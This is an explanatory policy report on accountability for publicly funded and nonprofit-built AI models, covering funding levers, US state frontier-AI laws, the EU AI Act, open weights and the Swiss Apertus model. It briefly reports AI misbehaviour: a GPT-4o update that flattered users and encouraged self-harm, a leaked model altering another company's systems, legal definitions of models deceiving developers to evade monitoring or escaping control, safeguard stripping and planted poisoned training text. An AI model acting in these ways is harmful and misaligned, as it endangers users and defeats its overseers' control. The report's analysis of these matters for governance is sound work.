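# Accountability standards for publicly funded and nonprofit-built AI models

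## Public and nonprofit model builders, and what accountability means

Companies such as Google, Anthropic and Alibaba build the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) models, but governments, universities and charities also build models or pay others to. A model is publicly funded if a state paid for all or a large part of its development through grants, contracts, salaries or time on a public supercomputer. A nonprofit-built model comes from an organisation that may not distribute profits to owners, such as a charity, a foundation or a research association. Both kinds raise the question of whether a maker should face more scrutiny than a company does when the public or a charity pays for its model. More scrutiny could mean outside audits, safety tests before release, or a duty to publish facts such as where the training data came from.

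One reason to hold publicly funded builders to a higher standard is that taxpayers can't stop paying a builder they distrust, as a company's customers can. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public investment in AI, argues that the public should have ultimate control over the systems it pays for. It adds that public builders, because they aren't competing commercially, can develop high safety standards that the rest of the industry then chooses or has to adopt.

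One argument against a stricter duty for public and nonprofit builders is that a model's danger depends on what it can do and how many people use it, not on who funds it. Most of these models also have small audiences. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), who favour public AI, compared monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in late January 2026 in *Position*. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million, Pythia (from the nonprofit EleutherAI) had 900,000, and OLMo 3-7B (from the nonprofit Ai2) had 170,000. There are exceptions, such as a model linking language and sound from the nonprofit LAION, which had 14 million. Download counts are also only a rough guide, since one server can fetch the same file many times. Tan and colleagues concede that safety work needs sustained money, which volunteer groups and poorly funded organisations can't reliably provide. A stricter duty might therefore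 fall on the builders least able to pay for it.

### Four kinds of builder

State institutes and universities build some models with their own staff, such as Apertus, from Switzerland's federal universities and national supercomputing centre. Elsewhere the state pays companies to build them, as in South Korea's national contest, where firms compete for public support to make a domestic model. Independent nonprofits such as Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, have no owners and may take money from both donors and governments. Other nonprofits control companies. OpenAI, the best-known example, began as a charity, and a nonprofit foundation still controls the business that sells ChatGPT.

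These categories overlap. LAION is a German nonprofit that trained its models on public supercomputers in Germany and Italy, so its models are both nonprofit-built and publicly funded. BLOOM, a 2022 language model, came out of a volunteer research project led by the company Hugging Face and was trained on a French public supercomputer. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, uses "public AI" for systems that public institutions develop or merely support. That definition is too broad to establish what each builder owes and to whom. A university answers to a ministry, while a company that receives state money answers to its shareholders, and to the state only as far as their agreement requires. An independent nonprofit answers to its board and to whoever oversees charities. A foundation that controls a company has a charitable purpose to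 serve, while the company's investors want a return.

### How a language model is made, and what an auditor can learn

In an audit, someone independent of a model's developer examines the model or the developer against stated criteria. What the auditor can find out depends on which stage of the developer's work they can see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes these stages in detail.

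Developers first collect text, remove duplicates and filter out unwanted material. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the model's internal connections. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. An auditor with access to this stage can learn where the text came from, whether the developer had the right to use it, what the filters removed and how much computing power the training used.

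*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which filtering the pretraining data sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One method used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team's filtering, applied to an OpenAI model, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues can't say precisely why the results differ, partly because developers often don't publish how much data they filtered. An auditor therefore learns very little from a developer who reports only that it filtered the data.

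Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. To turn it into an assistant, developers post-train it. They show it examples of good answers, then reward it for responses that people prefer or that pass automated checks. They alternate this training with testing until the model meets their specification. At this stage, an auditor can ask for the instructions given to human raters, the rewards, and the results of safety tests, which measure whether the model gives dangerous help, misleads users, or acts against the intentions of its developers and users. Results from versions that failed are also worth asking for.

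At release, the developer decides who gets the model and in what form. The facts to check are the final test results, the licence, and whether the released version is the one that was tested. Deployment puts the model inside a product, with a chat window, filters and perhaps web access. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the product around it. A company that runs its own product holds usage records, complaints and incident reports, while a university that posts a model for others to run may have none of these.

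### Accountability and transparency

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution, which makes it hard to tell whether a model builder is accountable. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and many scholars have since used his definition. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

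Suppose a university lab trains a model with a research council's money. In Bovens's terms, the lab is the actor and the council is the forum. The lab reports which data it used and why. The council asks why the lab skipped a test for dangerous chemistry, finds the answer inadequate and withholds the next payment. Bovens would call this accountability only if the forum can impose a sanction, though it need not use that power. Without that possibility, the actor is only providing information. Some scholars disagree and would accept reporting and debate alone as accountability.

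The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. Bovens gives the example of audit offices, which can expose waste but usually rely on parliament to force a change. By the same reasoning, a government testing institute with no power to ban anything could still be part of an accountability relationship, provided a ministry or funder acts on its findings.

A builder can be transparent without being accountable. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated documents setting out how they planned to manage the risks of more capable models. If one of them promised to hold back any model that crossed a stated danger level and then released one anyway, anyone could read the promise and see the breach. But such commitments were still largely voluntary, and where no law backed them, no official body could demand an explanation or impose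 a penalty. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because Bovens accepts informal obligations and counts bad publicity as a consequence. Still, a university or charity that prides itself on openness could realistically publish everything it knows and answer to nobody.

### Levers that funders and states hold

Public money for research often comes as a grant, and the recipient accepts the grant's conditions as duties in return. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a federal agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's own use. When it wants to support a public purpose instead, it uses a grant if it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work (*31 USC 6304*) and a cooperative agreement if it does (*31 USC 6305*). An agency that buys a chatbot for its own staff signs a procurement contract, and one that pays a university to train a model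 for everyone awards a grant. If agency scientists will help choose the data or run the tests, the award should be a cooperative agreement, which involves officials while the work can still be changed.

The funding agency enforces the terms of both grants and cooperative agreements. Under eCFR's *§ 200.339 Remedies for noncompliance*, part of the federal rules on awards, an agency can add special conditions when a recipient breaks the terms. If it decides these won't fix the problem, it can withhold payments, refuse to cover costs, suspend or end the award, deny the project further money, or start proceedings to debar the recipient from federal funding more widely.

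Agencies can also end grants for reasons unrelated to a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) sets out the current rule, under which an agency may end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The second Trump administration has ended billions of dollars' worth of awards, often because they did not fit its policies. In May 2026 the White House budget office and 41 other agencies and departments proposed broadening the rule to let an agency end an award whenever it decides that doing so is in its own interest. Congress has blocked that change until 11 December 2026, as Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reported. This much discretion gives a funder great power over a builder, but ending a grant without judging the builder's conduct isn't accountability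 in Bovens's sense.

A procurement contract gives an agency more say over the product than a grant does. The agency writes the specification, so it can require audits, named safety tests and a right to inspect the training data. A Colorado State University comparison for its researchers lists the sponsor's involvement in the scope of work as "none" for grants and "substantial" for contracts, which follow a separate set of federal rules. The agency's contracting officer enforces the terms and can reject work that fails the specification or terminate the contract for default.

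Control over computing time may be the most underrated way to hold these builders accountable. Public supercomputing centres award hours to projects that apply for them. Tan and colleagues note that several European language models, including Sweden's GPT-SW3 and Finland's Poro, relied mainly on such public resources. The centre or the body that allocates its hours can attach conditions, suspend a project's access or turn down its next application. Losing access could end a project that is halfway through pretraining and has no other machine to use.

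Charity law regulates the organisation and barely covers the models it builds. In the United States, a state attorney general can sue to keep a charity's assets serving its stated purpose, and the tax authority can revoke its exemption. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission can open an inquiry and remove trustees. These officials look for diverted money and neglected purposes, so they have little basis to act on a badly tested model unless the charity's stated purpose includes safety.

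General regulation applies regardless of who paid for a model, except where there are exemptions. In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models (those able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks) and can fine their providers. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the expert review of the same name.

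### Why open weights matter

Many public and nonprofit builders give their models away, but they differ in how much they release. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone may download, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, or enough detail to rebuild the data. Meta's Llama 4 is open-weight only. BLOOM is between the two because its developers released the weights, data and code but put restrictions on use.

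Either kind of openness makes a model easier to audit. When outsiders test a closed model over the internet, the developer can watch the tests or cut off access, and the testers often can't confirm which version they are testing. Downloading the weights avoids these problems. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that outsiders can then check a developer's claims against what the model does. Some of them work for Z.AI, which releases such models, so they have a stake in this argument, but it seems right. Tan and colleagues say that researchers who have the weights but not the data and post-training methods can only observe outputs. That slightly understates the value of the weights, which researchers can also use to study a model's internal workings. But inspecting the weights won't give an auditor a full list of what the developer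 trained on or filtered out. For that, the auditor needs a fully open model or a right to see the records.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they release it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but other copies stay in circulation. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that retraining on ordinary, harmless data can weaken them by accident.

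Policymakers are debating whether open-weight models should face extra requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or be exempt from reporting rules because outsiders can already inspect them.

Open releases are also hard to fit to Bovens's definition, in which an actor answers for its conduct after the fact. A funder who discovers a skipped safety test after an open release can stop the payments and bar the lab from future grants, but every copy of the model will still work. Bovens accepts that a forum may hold a veto over an actor's decisions, and for an open release a veto is the only consequence that can change who ends up with the model. Someone must be able to use it before the weights are released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two arrangements that would make that possible: giving auditors full access before release, and releasing the model in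 stages to progressively larger groups.

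## What the law asks of commercial labs, and whom it exempts

A stricter standard for public and nonprofit builders would have to exceed what the law already requires of companies. In the United States, those requirements come from the states, because Congress has not made safety reviews of AI models mandatory. California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. All three follow the same basic template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWT.

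Under that template, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. Whoever trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers.

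### Duties of all frontier developers, and of large ones

California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. These requirements are easy to meet, because the report needn't mention training data or safety tests, and an ordinary model card (the fact sheet that developers usually post with a model) will do if it covers the required items.

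Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. They also include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

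Large frontier developers have to do much more. Each must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. Its transparency reports must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally every three months, unless it arranges another schedule.

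The developer writes the framework and chooses its own danger thresholds, but it must then follow the framework, and California can fine a large developer that doesn't. A company can still promise very little, but this is a real change because such promises used to be mostly voluntary.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
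| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties in the last row apply only to large frontier developers. A research institute with $50 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports, but the attorney general of California or New York couldn't fine it for failing to do so. In Bovens's terms, it would have an obligation to explain itself but face no formal consequence for failing to. Under one California provision that does apply to smaller developers, staff who work on safety risks can sue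 any frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. New York has no such protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and officials publish only anonymised totals once a year. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

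New York is preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the attorney general had set up a dedicated team and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services had opened registration. However, an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the New York and California laws could be prime targets, according to DWT.

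### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

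The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short, and whether its senior staff have the power to enforce its framework. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to state officials, but the act does not require it to send them the full report.

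The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and the auditor does not have to test the model. A developer that faithfully follows a lax framework could therefore get a better report than one that sometimes breaks demanding rules. Extending the audit to universities or charities would mostly show whether they follow their own frameworks. Funders would find that useful, but it is much less than an auditor could in principle learn from records of training data and failed tests.

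### Who falls outside the state laws

Most developers are exempt because they don't use enough computing power. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislators chose that threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they wrote in the act that models below it might eventually need legislation too. From January 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year.

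The AI Alliance (2025), an association of technology companies, universities and nonprofits, called computing power a bad proxy for risk when it opposed New York's original bill. It argued that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and that small models already compete with the largest ones. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also implies that a fixed threshold exempts too many developers if small models can be dangerous. The remedy might be to test what models can do rather than to drop the duties.

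The revenue test then exempts most of the nonprofits that might meet the computing threshold, because few charities or research institutes take in $500 million a year. Large universities may not be exempt, since the laws count gross revenue, not just revenue from AI. A private university with a hospital can easily pass $500 million, and if it trained a frontier model in California, it could fall into the same category as Google. A rich company couldn't avoid the test by putting itself under a charity's control, because the laws add together the revenue of organisations when one controls the other or both are under common control.

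New York goes further and explicitly exempts some builders. Its amended act doesn't apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models (New York State Senate, 2026). A New York university that sold a frontier chatbot would presumably lose the exemption for that activity. The exemption doesn't cover universities in other states. California's law has no academic exemption, as Morrison Foerster observe.

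The act, New York's main AI safety law, also gives Empire AI a blanket exemption that is not limited to research. Under the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), Empire AI is a not-for-profit corporation that runs a state-owned computing institute at the University at Buffalo. SUNY, the state university system, says Empire AI has more than $500 million in public and private backing and lists ten member institutions.

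The exemption probably makes little practical difference for now. In August 2026, Governor Hochul's office described the consortium's new $40 million supercomputer as the most powerful academic research computer in the country (*Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026). But $40 million doesn't buy the tens of thousands of chips that companies use to train the largest models, so Empire AI is unlikely to reach 10^26 operations soon. If it did, the act would give New York no power to ask what it had built.

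Government agencies may be exempt because of how some laws define "person". In New York and Illinois, only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and both laws define the term to cover individuals, companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". A model that a state agency trained itself would therefore seem to fall outside both laws, whatever its size. SB 53 does not define "person".

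California's SB 53 also creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the state would place inside the University of California if possible. The planners must recommend how to choose which users and projects get time on it. Those recommendations would be an obvious place for testing or disclosure conditions, but the law doesn't tell the planners to include any. The plan goes ahead only if the legislature provides the money.

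### Universities and the campaign against the RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than the law that takes effect in 2027. It would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul then negotiated changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her proposed replacement text copied SB 53 nearly word for word. The final law dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

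Some universities belonged to a group that campaigned against the bill. Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the AI Alliance had spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people. The alliance began running the advertisements on 23 November 2025, claiming that the bill would "stifle job growth". Its members include Meta and IBM, as well as New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and Notre Dame.

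This doesn't show that the universities opposed the bill. Field asked them whether they knew about the advertisements. Only Northeastern replied, and it gave no comment before publication. A university can join an association for its research projects without approving its lobbying or even hearing about it. The advertisements were a small part of the opposition, which included a political committee that received money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president.

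The bill posed little threat to the universities as model builders. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier versions already exempted academic research. In its June 2025 letter, the alliance called the bill "unworkable" because a developer that gives away its weights can't foresee or control what others do with them. It predicted that companies would stop releasing large open models in New York, leaving startups to pay for closed ones. That would also hurt university researchers, since many of them study models that companies release. But the alliance was responding to a version of the bill that included a release ban. The final law lets a developer release any model, provided it publishes the required documents and follows its own framework.

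### The European Union's exemptions

The exemptions in the EU's AI Act depend on what a developer does with a model and how it releases it, and the act has no revenue test. Article 2(6) excludes models that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train and study a model of any size in its own laboratory without taking on the act's duties for model providers.

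If the university publishes the model under a licence that lets any business use the weights, it is harder to claim that research is the sole purpose. The act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. The university's remaining argument would be that posting the weights for free isn't a commercial activity. It isn't clear whether that argument would succeed if the model ends up in companies' products.

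Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models on the EU market four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for models under a free and open-source licence, provided that the weights, the architecture and information on usage are public. The other two still apply, so a small European charity that gives its model away has to tell the public something about its training data, which the three American state laws don't require even of the largest companies.

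The open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models, whether companies or nonprofits, must evaluate them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so even a provider with little turnover can be fined up to €15 million.

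The EU AI Act subjects public bodies to extra scrutiny when they use AI. Article 27 requires public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. This requirement covers most kinds of system that the act classes as high-risk. The assessment must cover who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, including Article 27, to as late as December 2027.

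So a city that uses AI to decide who gets a welfare payment has stricter duties than an ordinary business that uses a similar system, while a state institute that builds a model has the same duties as a company, or possibly fewer. There is a reasonable case for this difference, because a welfare office has power over particular people who can't go elsewhere, and a model's builder usually doesn't. But Article 27 still rests on the idea that public status can justify a stricter duty.

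### Where a public model falls

Apertus, the Swiss model, shows how these thresholds work for a publicly funded builder. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which they split the text. A standard estimate allows six operations for each parameter and each token: about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. That gives

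6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is about 6% of the American threshold and 63% of the European one. The state-law duties therefore don't apply to Apertus, and the EU doesn't presume that it carries systemic risk, though its makers set out to meet the EU's transparency rules anyway. The estimate leaves out post-training, which would have had to add more than half as much computation again to push the model past 10^25.

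A model of the same size would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens. Passing the American states' threshold of 10^26 would take about 238 trillion tokens or a far bigger model. A European public model trained with modestly more compute could thus take on the EU's full systemic-risk duties and lose the open-source relief, while still falling below the American states' threshold.

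### What companies disclose in practice

Legal duties are only part of the commercial baseline, since companies also publish information that no law requires. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford-led team, measures how much they publish. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how the company distributes it and monitors its use.

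The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average had been 58 the year before, but the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, which explains part of the fall. IBM's score is more relevant here because it suggests a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business.

The 2025 index scored only companies, so it can't show whether public and nonprofit builders disclose more than commercial ones. A high score is also weak evidence of safety, because a developer can get a point for openly describing a poor practice.

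### Testing before release

None of the state laws requires developers to give the government their models before release, but the federal government has been moving towards that by agreement. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*, a South Korean news report from August 2026, described a White House meeting on 4 August with executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others. Under the proposal discussed, companies would give government testers up to 30 days' access to closed models with significant national security risks, to measure how well the models carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were already taking part in pre-release tests at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

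The meeting also discussed leaving out open-weight models. Nine days later, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme "apparently" excludes them, but stressed how little the administration had made public. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology firms.

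MacCarthy objects that deciding to publish a model's weights doesn't make the model safer. During a cybersecurity test, a testing firm's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing that version from tests that its predecessor would face.

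Testers can switch off an open model's safeguards and measure what the model can do without them. This may be the most useful test for an open model, because its developer can't recall it. It also addresses the common objection that users can strip the safeguards in minutes, so a test of the original shows little about the model criminals will use. MacCarthy answers that objection less fully by pointing out that people can remove safeguards from closed models as well. That is true, but the company running a closed model can watch for abuse and cut people off.

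MacCarthy also wants the government to ban open models that fail. Others think a ban would be futile because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and that American law can reach these companies. A ban would keep a dangerous model away from ordinary businesses, but a determined group with its own hardware and an early copy would still have it.

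This argument especially affects public and nonprofit builders because many of them publish their weights. Today's public models are probably too weak to interest testers looking for national security risks. But if the exclusion stands and a university or charity releases an open model as capable as the companies' closed ones, federal testers will have no arrangement for examining it before its release.

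## Apertus, the Swiss state-funded model

Training Apertus took too little computing power to trigger the American state laws or the EU's systemic-risk rules, so its makers decided for themselves most of what to test and disclose. Their choices give some idea of what a public builder does when the law requires little.

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use. Version 1.5, which can also handle images and audio, followed in July 2026.

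The supercomputing centre granted the project time on its Alps machine, according to *Apertus*, the developers' main paper (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports the computing used but not its cost in francs. The larger model's main training run took about 6 million hours of chip time, on up to 4,096 chips at once.

The centre that granted the machine time was the obvious body to hold this project to account, or its "forum" in Bovens's terms, but the centre's staff helped build the model and co-wrote the paper. A funder that also helps build the model can ask good technical questions, but it is less likely to judge the work harshly or refuse the next grant.

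Few of the project's duties came from AI law. Switzerland isn't in the EU, and it is unclear whether offering a free download brings the universities under the AI Act's rules on copyright and training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues designed their data filters to comply with those rules and similar ones anyway. They voluntarily went further by applying website owners' opt-outs to data collected earlier, training the model not to memorise text, publishing their code and writing a charter for the model's behaviour. It is harder to say whether removing personal data was voluntary, because data protection law restricts the use of such data without prescribing a method.

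### What went into the model, and what came out

The developers pretrained Apertus only on openly available data, in 1,811 languages. Most of it came from existing collections of web pages, and about 40% was not in English. Anyone can get openly available data, but the people who wrote the pages did not necessarily agree to this use.

To respect owners who had objected, the developers relied on robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated crawlers may collect from a website. Most developers who check this file do so only when they collect a page. The Apertus team applied the January 2025 versions of these files to everything collected since 2013, removing content from websites that blocked any one of about a dozen AI crawlers. If a newspaper blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2024, for example, the team also removed its articles from 2015 from the training data.

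This removed about 8% of the project's English tokens and 4% of the rest. The main multilingual collection shrank from 47 trillion tokens to 45 trillion.

The rule still favours the developer over the owner. The team checked the million largest English-language sites and the million largest sites in other languages, and treated a site as usable if it had no robots.txt file or had gone offline. Content from small publishers who had never heard of robots.txt therefore stayed in the training data, as did content from anyone who objected after January 2025.

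The treatment of personal data was also limited. Software replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but such pattern-matching doesn't catch a person's name or medical history. The developers skipped this step for mathematics and code, where it produced too many false alarms. A separate filter looked for bigotry, violence and abuse, and removed the 5% of web documents it rated most toxic in each of nine languages. None of the filters targeted instructions for weapons or hacking, the kind of data filtering that Casper and colleagues found promising for open models.

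#### The Goldfish objective

Language models can memorise passages and repeat them word for word, which creates copyright and privacy problems. The Goldfish objective reduces this by changing how training scores the model's predictions. Ordinary training corrects the model's guess at every token, while Goldfish training ignores some tokens:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L is the penalty that training is designed to minimize. P is the probability the model gave to the correct token, xₜ, after reading the tokens before it. Gₜ is 0 for an ignored token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not ignored.

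Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The baker sold forty loaves before noon", and training ignores "forty". The model still uses "forty" as context when it learns to predict "loaves", but it never learns to predict "forty" itself. If someone later prompts it with "The baker sold", it has to guess the number, and a wrong guess may make the rest of the text differ from the original.

Apertus's developers ignored about one token in 50 during training, so a passage of 500 tokens has about ten gaps. If the model predicted each gap correctly half the time, its chance of reproducing the whole passage would be (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. If the gaps fell on easy words that it predicted correctly 90% of the time, the chance would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the method protects predictable text less well than unpredictable text.

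The gaps must fall in the same places in every copy of a passage, or the model would learn the missing words from another copy. The software ensures this by deciding whether to ignore each token based on a fingerprint computed from the 50 tokens before it.

To test Goldfish training, the developers planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. They then gave the finished model the start of each passage and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was below 0.2 even for passages repeated 128 times, which is about what unrelated texts score. In a smaller experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary training gave about 0.97 at 128 repetitions, while Goldfish training gave at most about 0.35.

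The method fails for texts that circulate in many slightly different copies, because one extra line break changes the fingerprint and moves the gaps. Of 10,672 planted passages, the model largely reproduced 22, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. Those works are free of copyright, but the model could presumably reproduce a widely copied song lyric in the same way.

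#### What the developers published

Anyone can download the model's weights, the training code and the scripts that rebuild the training data. OSAI Index's *Apertus*, an outside catalogue entry from September 2025, also lists checkpoints, which are weights saved at many stages of training. With these, a researcher can find out when the model developed a bias or a dangerous ability, and which data it was training on at the time. An auditor would therefore have most of what they need without asking permission.

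Hernández-Cano and colleagues also disclose unflattering details. They suspect that they adjusted the larger model's weights in steps that were too small, and say that a tight schedule kept them from trying other settings. They added a small amount of deliberately "poisoned" text to the training data to study how planted text affects a model. A government office considering Apertus would want to know about the planted text, and can learn about it from their disclosure.

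### A Swiss charter and a Chinese judge

After pretraining, the developers taught the model to follow instructions and then adjusted its answers on controversial subjects to fit a Swiss AI Charter. They wrote the charter's 11 articles to reflect Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and respect for privacy. One article requires the AI to leave decisions to humans and to avoid any form of self-preservation or power-seeking.

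The developers then surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Among those who passed an attention check and took a position, agreement with the charter's articles averaged 97.3%. That is weak evidence of a public mandate, because few people would object to a chatbot being accurate, polite and safe. Respondents ranked the article on supporting collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss of them, near the bottom in importance. The developers plan to open the charter to wider revision.

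Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored Apertus's answers against the charter without human raters. It received the full charter, a question and an answer, and gave a score from 1 to 9 with no explanation. It also scored ten answers to each question from an earlier version of Apertus. The reward for a new answer was the fraction of those ten that it matched or outscored, so an answer that scored at least as high as eight of them earned 0.8. Training then made highly ranked answers more likely.

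The developers also used Qwen to label which questions were controversial, and its labels matched human ones 73% of the time. To check its charter scores, they had Qwen make good answers worse step by step and looked at whether the scores fell. This shows that Qwen can identify a bad answer, but not that a Swiss citizen would agree with its reading of the charter. Because the method is public, anyone can see this weakness and repeat the scoring with a different judge.

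### Safety left to whoever deploys the model

Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make Apertus resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. They argue that whoever deploys the model must add that protection, because users can retrain any open model to remove its safeguards and too much caution makes a model less useful. In their safety notice, they tell users to deploy Apertus only after extensive adaptation and further testing.

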